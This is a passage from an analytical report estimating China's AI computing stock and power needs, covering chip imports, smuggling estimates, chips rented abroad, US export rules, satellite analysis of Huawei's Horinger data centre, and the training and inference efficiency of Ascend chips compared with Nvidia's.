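Weaker legal chips could turn out to matter more for electricity use. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with export rules, for over $35 billion at list price. If each card matched the H20, with 0.15 H100e and a 400-watt rating, the order would provide about 450,000 H100e. Doubling the rated power to cover the rest of the system gives 2.4 GW of IT power. That is twice the power that all 879,000 licensed chips would need, for half the computing. (The comparison with the H20 is only a guess, and the companies may not receive all the cards.)

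### Foreign chips already in China

ChinaTalk estimated China's total stock of AI computing before the first H200s arrived by adding up chips from each source. For legal purchases, it relied mainly on Epoch's sales estimates.

| Source of computing | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
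| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

China bought 1.5 million H20s, which provide 224,000 H100e, nearly half of the computing power from legally imported chips. About 116,000 H800s provide another quarter, although Nvidia could sell them for only about a year. But the H20s need about 1.2 GW of IT power, several times as much as the H800s.

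ChinaTalk's total range is wider than it needs to be because ChinaTalk added all the low ends together and all the high ends together, which would be right if every estimate were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a rough calculation gives about 2.2 to 4 million H100e. A second ChinaTalk article based its estimate on the computing that Chinese models need and also arrived at about 2.8 million.

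An official figure gives some support to ChinaTalk's estimate of the stock inside China. A reader commenting on its article pointed to a government speech that put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of 2025. If that means 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, compared with 1.8 million for ChinaTalk's three domestic categories combined.

### How analysts estimate smuggling

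Analysts estimate chip smuggling from court cases, press investigations and prices, because smugglers don't report their sales. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2024 comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and has a median of 140,000 smuggled chips and a 90% range of 17,500 to 780,000.

For 2025, ChinaTalk ran its own Monte Carlo simulation, which gives a range of plausible values to each uncertain input, such as how many chips a known smuggling network moved. A computer picks a value for each input at random, calculates the total, and repeats this 200,000 times. The median total was 312,000 H100e, and 90% of the totals fell between 176,000 and 565,000.

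The simulation can't be more reliable than its inputs, and one new case can change its estimate a lot. After news of an alleged plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia hardware to China, ChinaTalk raised its lower bound and the median rose from 240,000 to 312,000. At an illustrative price of $500,000 for an eight-chip B200 server, $2.6 billion would have bought about 42,000 chips, or 104,000 H100e, which is a third of the estimate for the year.

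A rough check comes from the Financial Times, which found that smugglers had brought at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips, mostly B200s, into China in one quarter of 2025. At the same illustrative price, that is 40,000 H100e a quarter, or 160,000 a year, just below ChinaTalk's lower bound. A lower figure is expected because reporters find only some of the trade.

Recent evidence confirms that smuggling continues but gives little indication of its scale. Huang told senators on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*. Since 2024, US authorities have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia decided to block sales to the company in October 2025, but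 its lawyer Tim Teter said he may not have told Nvidia's customers in South-East Asia (The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*). Some of them may therefore have kept selling to Megaspeed, and such resales are hard to count even when nobody is hiding them.

Prices suggest that smugglers meet only a small part of the demand. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan ($3 million) each in China by the end of October, according to CNA. Eight B300s would cost about $320,000 at the price Epoch assumes, roughly a ninth as much, although the server price also covers other parts. The high prices don't show that fewer chips are getting through, because demand has also grown.

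### How many gigawatts imports could fill

The GB200 draws about 2 kW per GPU, so filling 40 GW of IT power would take 20 million Blackwell chips. That is more than three times the 5.9 million AI chips of all kinds that Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2026. Over three years, China would need to buy about 6.7 million chips a year, still more than Nvidia's expected 2026 output. Nvidia's production is growing fast enough that it might be able to supply that many by 2029, but other customers would compete for the chips, and Washington would have to drop its ban.

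It would take about 30 million H200s to use the same 40 GW, because each draws only about 1.3 kW, including its share of server and network power.

McGuire considers a scenario in which Nvidia exports 3 million H200s to China in 2026:

**3 million × 1.32 kW ≈ 4 GW of IT power, or 5 GW of facility power at a PUE of 1.25**

**3 million × 1 H100e = 3 million H100e**

That is more than three times what Huawei will make this year, but only a tenth of the IT power in the forecast. If ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu split the chips equally, as McGuire supposes, each could fill a campus of about 1 GW.

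The January rule would not allow that many, because it limits China to half as many chips as American customers receive. Even if American customers bought all the rest of the 5.9 million chips that Nvidia made in 2026, China could receive no more than a third of the total, or about 2 million. Those chips would need 2.6 GW.

The next table gives several possibilities for 2027 to 2029. The smuggling case assumes all the chips are B200s, and the third row uses the earlier guess about the RTX Pro cards.

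| Imports, 2027 to 2029 | Chips | H100e | IT power filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling continues at ChinaTalk's 2025 rate | 0.4 million | 0.9 million | 0.8 GW |
| Beijing admits the H200s in Hong Kong | 0.6 million | 0.6 million | 0.8 GW |
| Nvidia delivers the RTX Pro order | 3 million | 0.5 million | 2.4 GW |
| 3 million H200s a year | 9 million | 9 million | 12 GW |
| 3 million Blackwell chips a year | 9 million | 22.5 million | 18 GW |

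The imports in the first three rows are possible without much change in policy, and together they come to about 4 GW. That is less than half of the 9 GW left unfilled in the high case for domestic production, and about a seventh of the 29 GW left unfilled in the low case. Importing 3 million H200s a year would fill the gap in the high case, but in the low case even 3 million Blackwell chips a year would leave 11 GW unfilled.

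Imported chips would provide more computing per gigawatt than domestic ones. Nine million H200s would use 12 GW and add 9 million H100e, while the domestic chips in the low case would use 11 GW and add 5.6 million. If China could get the same number of Blackwell chips, they would provide four times as much computing as all the domestic chips.

### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies also use American chips without importing them. The largest category in ChinaTalk's count is the roughly 1 million H100e that they rent in data centres outside China, especially in South-East Asia. The biggest uncertainty is a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. These chips can train and run Chinese models, but they draw power from foreign grids, so they don't count towards fifty gigawatts in China.

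They are also more efficient than most chips inside China. A million H100e in Blackwell systems would need about 0.8 GW. The nearly 4 GW of leasing abroad that Everlyn and colleagues expected by 2029 would provide about 5 million H100e if the chips were all Blackwell. That is nearly as much computing as Chinese factories make over three years in the low case, and it would need about a third of the power.

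ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs, because of long-distance signal delays. These delays would seriously hamper a training run spread over several countries. They matter much less if all the chips are at one site, because the chips exchange data mostly with each other and the engineers in China only send instructions and receive results. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

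The US government tolerated this arrangement for years. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity did not count as exporting chips, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The licensing rule of 19 November 2026 ended this. Data centres already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster. Most exports of advanced chips to those four countries and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the buyer is American.

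BIS also says its 2023 rules already prohibited much of this business. Morrison Foerster says that position is open to challenge, and the 90-day deadline could lead to lawsuits. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports an exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products users see. The exemption could help ByteDance, whose video apps depend on such systems, but it won't cover training chatbots.

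The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion. At $40,000 a chip, that is 1.1 to 1.6 million B300s, which would draw 2 to 3 GW. Not all of them would have served Chinese companies, since the rule also affects other buyers in the five countries. Even so, the estimate suggests Chinese companies were on course to gain far more computing in 2027 by renting abroad than by buying legal chips at home. Nvidia expects no loss of revenue, because other customers are waiting for the same chips.

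### The argument over loosening controls

Supporters of H200 sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology. Huang has said for years that keeping Nvidia out of China helps its Chinese competitors. If Chinese engineers write their software for Nvidia chips, Huawei gets less money and less practice in fixing its own software, and China would be more exposed to a later cutoff by Washington. Kessler argued similarly in January that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

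McGuire objects that the extra computing would help China immediately. He calculates that 3 million H200s in one year would be more than China could make itself until 2028 or 2029. This roughly matches the production estimates above, in which Chinese companies reach 3 million H100e a year in 2028 in the high case and in 2029 in the low case. McGuire also expects Chinese cloud companies to use extra chips to compete with American ones abroad.

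The effect of imports depends largely on whether they would replace Chinese chips or add to them. Selling H200s to China would take little business from Huawei while the HBM shortage limits its output. The argument for selling chips to keep China dependent on them gets stronger later in the decade if CXMT solves its memory problems, because Huawei would then have to compete for buyers.

Beijing's import limits also weaken the dependence argument. Beijing allows H200s mainly for training and steers inference to Chinese chips, so China gets American hardware where its own is weakest and Huawei keeps a protected market. A Chinese government that wanted to avoid dependence would do this whether or not Washington loosened its controls.

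McGuire thought China's earlier refusal of H20s was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. But Beijing still refused most H200s after Washington approved them, which suggests that it really wants to protect domestic suppliers. It could also be holding out for Blackwell chips, and Trump's comments on 1 December give it some reason to wait.

The November rule may change Beijing's position on the H200s in Hong Kong. If Chinese companies lose the million or so H100e they rent abroad, the H200s could replace more than half of that capacity, and the companies would have a stronger case for letting the chips into the mainland. China's commerce ministry has instead promised unspecified countermeasures against the rule.

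## What running Chinese clusters deliver

Huawei clusters probably deliver 10 to 30% of their peak computing speed when they train a model and 4 to 20% when they run one for users. Nvidia clusters also run far below their peak, so the gap between Huawei and Nvidia matters more than how far either falls short. In training, Huawei's chips seem to reach only a third to six-tenths as much of their peak as Nvidia's do. The evidence on inference conflicts, and Huawei reports much better results than Goldman Sachs does.

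### Why clusters fall short of their peak

A chip reaches its peak speed only when all its arithmetic units are busy, which depends heavily on software. Nvidia's CUDA platform gives developers fast, well-tested versions of the operations that AI models use most, along with compilers and debugging tools. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is open source and works with PyTorch, a popular framework for writing AI models, according to TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026* (2026). Developers can therefore move a model to Huawei's Ascend chips without rewriting it from scratch, but any operation that CANN runs slowly will delay the rest. Epoch AI describes Chinese chip software as unreliable, badly documented and full of bugs.

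Large models also have to run on many chips at once, and a chip does no arithmetic while it waits for data from another. This waiting is worst for mixture-of-experts models, which most leading Chinese developers now build. These models contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. The experts sit on different chips, so the chips have to exchange tokens constantly.

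Huawei's Pangu team measured the effect in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), using model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of the chips' peak arithmetic capacity used for the model's own calculations. The team's first setup reached 18.9% on about 4,000 Ascend chips. The team then rearranged the traffic between chips, overlapped it with calculation, freed up memory and spread the experts more evenly. On about 6,000 chips, MFU rose to 30.0% and each chip processed about 1.6 times as many tokens per second.

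Those results come from Huawei's own engineers, training a model they had designed for the company's chips. They simulated about 10,000 designs to find one suited to Ascend hardware, which has a lot of arithmetic capacity relative to its memory and link speeds. Other developers would probably start closer to 18.9%. Huawei reached an MFU of about 40%, which is 35% higher in relative terms, with a smaller model, *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025).

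Slow links also hurt Nvidia's export chips. The H800's links within a server run at 400 GB/s instead of the H100's 900. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that because of this, DeepSeek avoided splitting individual calculations across chips during training. It also had chips communicate while they calculated. Chinese developers therefore had practice in designing models around slow links before they moved to Ascend.

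Failures also waste time. The chips in a large training run advance in step, so one broken machine can hold up thousands of others until engineers restart the run from its last saved copy. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) assumes that a large Ascend cluster makes progress only 40 to 75% of the time. That may be too pessimistic, since the food-delivery company Meituan reported in its *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) that its cluster was available for 98.48% of a 30-day run, losing about 11 hours. But the report calls the chips only "accelerators", so they may not have been Chinese, and availability doesn't measure how fast the cluster ran.

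Chips that serve users also sit idle when demand is low. ChinaTalk estimates that processors doing inference are busy about 40% of the time, a figure that applies to any country. China has an extra problem because its chips come from many manufacturers. Cunningham points out that chips with different software, links and number formats can't easily work together on one training run, although they can handle separate jobs such as experiments and inference. The largest runs will therefore have to rely mostly on Huawei.

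### What satellites show at Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026), Cottier and Bye estimated its computing power from satellite photographs and public records.

Cottier and Bye started by identifying the buildings that hold AI chips. The campus has three zones of almost identical three-storey buildings, but those in the North zone have too few cooling towers for AI servers, which tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average. That left four finished buildings. From the type, size and number of their cooling units, they estimated that the buildings could support 286 MW of IT power.

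Three of the four buildings appeared to be running by August. Vapour was rising from a cooling tower at one of them, and coloured ghosting around the fans in another photograph suggests that the blades were turning. Epoch expects the fourth to open in December.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the IT power in use at 170 MW, rising to 216 MW once the fourth building opens. The 216 MW is about 76% of 286 MW, which matches the reported share of the area's racks that hold servers.

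Satellite images don't show which chips are inside the buildings, so Cottier and Bye used Epoch's estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed that chips start work four months after they are sold. On that timing, the first building holds mostly 910Cs and some older 910Bs, and the others hold only 910Cs. This gives about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs in operation, which together equal 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

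The estimate passes two rough checks. The 910Cs would be about 11% of the 907,000 that Huawei had sold by the end of March, which is plausible for its flagship site. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch also looked at the campus's 304 MW substation and 230 MW of backup generators. If 304 MW is the most the substation can supply, it could run 216 MW of IT equipment at a PUE of 1.25, which would need 270 MW, but not 286 MW, which would need about 358 MW.

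Dividing a cluster's computing by its IT power allows a comparison with the 520 H100e per megawatt calculated from the CloudMatrix 384's specifications. Epoch AI estimates that the VNET campus in Ulanqab, which it thinks ByteDance may use, has 123,000 H100e.

**Horinger: 81,000 H100e ÷ 170 MW ≈ 476 H100e per megawatt**

**VNET Ulanqab: 123,000 H100e ÷ 221 MW ≈ 557 H100e per megawatt**

Both are within 10% of 520, but this is weak confirmation because only the power estimate comes from the photographs. Epoch converted power to computing using assumptions about the efficiency and availability of Huawei's chips, and it counts each 910C as 0.76 H100e, the same rating used to calculate the 520. The VNET figures show how much the result depends on such assumptions. At each stage of construction, and in the projection for 2027, Epoch credits the campus with 549 to 580 H100e for every megawatt it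 adds, which is what a fixed multiplier would produce.

Horinger also works out at 1.5 kW per chip, almost the same as the 1.46 kW in a CloudMatrix. This agreement shows that Epoch's assumptions are consistent with the specifications, but not that anyone has measured the efficiency of a Chinese cluster. The same caution applies to Epoch's cost estimates, since they come to about $38 million per megawatt at both sites.

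A sixth building at Horinger gives a more independent figure, because the chip count comes from a report about the building. It can reportedly hold 100,000 accelerators and will use Ascend 950 chips. Epoch assumes that 950DTs will fill 76% of that capacity, and expects the building to add 37,000 H100e and 135 MW in early 2028. That is about 275 H100e per megawatt, or 1.8 kW per chip. At that rate, 40 GW of IT power would support 11 million H100e instead of the 21 million calculated for CloudMatrix systems. The building may have more power than its chips will need, and H100e understates how useful the 950DT is for work at 4 bits. Still, this suggests that 520 H100e per megawatt could be too high for the chips Huawei will be selling in 2027.

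Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Most of that gap comes from size. If Colossus 2 gets about 1,240 H100e per megawatt, as Nvidia's GB200 systems do, it uses around 0.9 GW, five times as much as Horinger. Better chips account for the remaining factor of about 2.6.

Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two sites, the VNET campus and Huawei's campus in Wuhu, that are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Reaching forty gigawatts of IT power would take about 235 campuses of Horinger's current size.

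### How many tokens Chinese chips produce

Running cooling fans don't show how much work the chips are doing. The most detailed public figures for inference come from Huawei. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on 910C chips and compared the speed with published results for Nvidia chips. Most of the team worked for Huawei and the rest for SiliconFlow, which serves AI models. The results for Nvidia's H100 use SGLang, a popular open-source inference program.

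| Tokens per second per chip | Ascend 910C | Nvidia H100 (SGLang) | Nvidia H800 (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill (reading the prompt), default settings | 5,655 | 6,288 | 4,026 |
| Prefill with ideal load balancing | 6,688 | 7,417 | 7,839 |
| Decode (writing the answer) | 1,943 | 2,172 | 1,850 to 2,325 |

The 910C was about 10% slower than the H100 in both stages. Zuo and colleagues emphasise tokens per unit of peak arithmetic, on which the 910C beats the H100 by 17 to 19%. This shows that their software uses the chip well, but a low peak also improves a chip's score on this measure. An operator cares more about tokens per chip and per watt. Huawei's system produced roughly 80% as many decode tokens per watt, counting each chip's share of system power as 1.46 kW for the 910C and about 1.32 kW for an H100 in a server of the usual design.

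There is good reason to be cautious about these results. The figures with ideal load balancing are projections, and both decode results assume that 70% of the tokens the system guesses ahead of time are correct. The Nvidia systems also handled larger batches in decode, and both Nvidia chips are from a generation that dates from 2022.

Total output from Huawei's system also falls sharply when users want faster answers. A 910C produced 1,943 tokens a second in total when each user received about 20 a second, but only 538 when each received about 67.

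The team had to convert the model to 8-bit integers because the 910C lacks 8-bit floating point. This doesn't seem to have hurt accuracy much, since the converted model scored about as well as DeepSeek's official service on 16 benchmarks.

Huawei's test results are hard to reconcile with Goldman's finding, reported by World Journal, that 910B and 910C servers produce only a sixth to a third as many tokens a day as H800 servers. In Huawei's tests, a 910C produced 84% to 105% as many decode tokens as an H800. If Goldman's upper figure is for the 910C, operators are getting only 30 to 40% of the performance Huawei measured. The 910B has about half the 910C's performance, so if the lower figure is for the 910B, the shortfall is the same.

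Less skill with CANN and idle servers could both explain the shortfall, but Goldman's figures don't show which matters more.

An estimate from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, falls between Huawei's results and Goldman's. According to a leaked transcript, Liang told investors in July 2026 that DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series (Blackwell) chips. Cunningham tested this four-to-one ratio with a model of the hardware, and estimated that 16,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips could in theory process 6.9 trillion tokens a day with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, counting both prompts and answers. Cunningham reduces this to between 3.1 and 4.8 trillion, or 45 to 70% of the theoretical figure, to allow for downtime and uneven demand.

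This works out to 190 to 300 million tokens a day for each Ascend chip. In a public benchmark, a rack of 72 GB300 chips processed about 79 billion tokens a day, or 1.1 billion per chip. That is 3.7 to 5.7 times as many as an Ascend chip, though the benchmark's shorter prompts and Nvidia-specific software favoured Nvidia. Cunningham settles on three to five times, which supports Liang's figure for inference.

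Cunningham's claim that a 950DT uses about as much energy per token as a GB300 is harder to accept. Cunningham also finds that it takes around three 950DTs to match one GB300's output. A GB200 system draws about 2 kW per GPU. If a GB300 system draws about the same, each 950DT could draw only about 0.65 kW, including its share of the network and the rest of the system. The CloudMatrix draws more than twice that per 910C, and Epoch's projection for the sixth Horinger building implies almost three times as much. Cunningham may have counted only the chip's own power. If the claim is right, though, newer Ascend systems would nearly close the efficiency gap in inference.

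### Training on domestic chips

DeepSeek's failed attempt to train its R2 model on Ascend chips is the clearest evidence that Chinese hardware can fall short in ways that specifications don't show. SemiAnalysis also reported in 2025 that Huawei's chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still served most of its tokens on Western hardware. Utilisation figures from successful runs leave out the computing wasted on failed ones.

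DeepSeek has since moved closer to Huawei. In April 2026 it released a preview of V4, optimised for Ascend, and Reuters reported that the company had used Ascend chips for some of the training. Neither company has said which part. Cunningham argues that 16,000 Ascends could handle DeepSeek's current inference and much of its post-training, which refines a model after it has learned from raw text. Most post-training consists of running many separate copies of a model, so slow links and failures do less damage. There is no evidence that DeepSeek used Ascends for pre-training, the much larger first stage, and both DeepSeek and its rival Moonshot still seem to keep Nvidia chips for their most important runs. But Gerke reports in *Huawei Ascend 950DT* that DeepSeek is planning a gigawatt-scale cluster of 950DTs, so it clearly expects them to be useful.

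It is uncertain whether Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, trained its GLM-5 model entirely on Huawei chips. A Hugging Face article, *GLM-5*, attributes the claim that it did to Reuters. The model's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), describes adapting the model to seven Chinese chip platforms, "from underlying kernels to upper-level inference frameworks", which concerns running the model rather than training it. Z.ai said that it had trained a less prominent model, the image generator GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei’s AI Chip* (2026). These accounts don't include how many chips Z.ai used or for how long, so we can't use them to judge the chips' efficiency.

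Meituan has given enough detail to estimate what one running Chinese cluster delivers. In its model card, *LongCat-2.0*, the company says it trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter model on more than 35 trillion tokens without reverting to an earlier saved copy. The Standard's *Chinas Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* reports that Meituan trained the model from scratch on 50,000 Chinese chips. The run took more than a month, according to Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), which summarises Meituan's own account.

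LongCat-2.0 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 48 billion of its parameters for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, two to process it and four to work out how the parameters should change:

**6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations**

Over 30 days, that comes to about 78 trillion useful operations a second for each of the 50,000 chips. Meituan hasn't named the chip but says it has less memory than the H800's 80 GB, so Cunningham infers that it was the 910B or something similar. A 910B has a peak of very roughly 375 trillion 16-bit operations a second, half that of the 910C, so the cluster delivered about 21% of its peak.

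XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* says that most observers think Meituan used the 910C, which would halve the result to 10%. The two views may be compatible, because a 910C has two dies with 64 GB of memory each, and if Meituan counted each die as a chip, the result is 21% again. Accounting for the run's full length, which was more than 30 days, would lower the figure, but including the part of the model's arithmetic that the formula leaves out would raise it.

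The estimate fits other reported numbers. XYZ Labs gives an MFU of over 30% for Meituan's LongCat-2.0, though Cunningham says Meituan hasn't disclosed its utilisation. A cluster with an MFU of 30% that made progress 70% of the time would deliver 21% of its peak computing. Reaching this MFU seems to have taken Meituan a lot of work. XYZ Labs reports that Meituan raised its MFU by half and cut daily failures by more than 70%, and Tabbit reports that linking up to 48 machines in fast groups increased training throughput by about 30%.

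Newer chips may do worse at first. In Cunningham's model, 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would take about 49 days (range 33 to 146) to pre-train a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3, while 50,000 GB300s could do it in about five days. K3 probably needed around 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, so the Ascend cluster would deliver about 11% of its 8-bit peak (range 4 to 17%) and the Nvidia cluster about 22%. Meituan's run suggests that the 4% lower bound is too low.

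A cluster half as fast can still train the same model if the developer waits longer or uses more chips. But the final training run may be a fifth or less of the computing used to develop a model, because researchers also test many designs and train smaller versions. Slow chips therefore delay every experiment as well as the final run.

China's largest domestic cluster, the Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou, adds little evidence on efficiency. Li visited the 100,000-card system for the state-run Global Times and reported that it could serve 5 to 10% of China's demand for tokens if it did nothing else, but didn't give a figure for that demand or name the model the estimate assumes. The cluster cools its chips by immersing them in liquid, and staff told Li that almost all the electricity goes into computing. Eliminating all cooling and other overhead would raise the IT power in a fifty-gigawatt buildout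 from 40 to 50 GW at most, a much smaller gain than closing the gap in chip efficiency would bring.

### The discount from peak to delivered computing

For training, the discount is the MFU multiplied by the share of time the cluster makes progress. Multiplying Pangu Ultra MoE's MFU of 18.9 to 30% by a share of 40 to 98% gives 8 to 29%, or roughly 10 to 30%. LongCat-2.0's 21% is in the middle of that range.

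Inference delivers a smaller share of peak arithmetic than training does on any chip, because decode speed depends mainly on memory. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token. On that basis, the 910C reached about 28% of its 8-bit peak in prefill and 10% in decode in Huawei's tests, while the H100 reached 24% and 8%. Multiplying the 910C's figures by 45 to 70%, Cunningham's allowance for downtime and uneven demand, gives 4 to 20% of peak.

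A comparison of Chinese and American chips must account for how much of their peak performance Chinese chips achieve relative to Nvidia's. In Cunningham's model, a GB300 does eight to ten times as much training work as either a 910C or a 950DT. Its peak performance is only about 3.3 times the 910C's and five times the 950DT's, so the share of peak that the two Ascend chips achieve is between a third and six-tenths of the GB300's share. For inference, Goldman's figures imply that the 910C's share of peak is about 44% of the H800's, while Huawei's results imply that it is about 117% of the H100's.

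The last row of the table applies this to the CloudMatrix's compute per watt, which is 42% of the GB200's. It assumes that there are enough chips to fill the halls, and that Blackwell chips reach about the same share of their peak in inference as the H100 and H800 do.

| | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Share of peak that Ascend clusters deliver | 10 to 30% | 4 to 20% |
| Share of peak relative to Nvidia's | 0.33 to 0.6 | 0.44 to 1.2 |
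| American Blackwell capacity that does the same work as fifty gigawatts of CloudMatrix systems | 7 to 13 GW | 9 to 25 GW |

Dylan Patel's estimate of twenty gigawatts is therefore reasonable for inference if operators come close to Huawei's published results, but it looks too high for training. The training range depends mostly on Cunningham's model, which no one has tested against a real training run on both kinds of chip.

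Better software could raise the yield of a fifty-gigawatt buildout without any additional chips. If Chinese developers raised the share of peak performance they achieve in training (MFU) from 20 to 30%, the effect would be the same as having 50% more chips. Huawei's Pangu team made a slightly larger improvement when it raised its MFU from 18.9 to 30%. Nvidia's customers will keep improving their software too, so China would not necessarily catch up.
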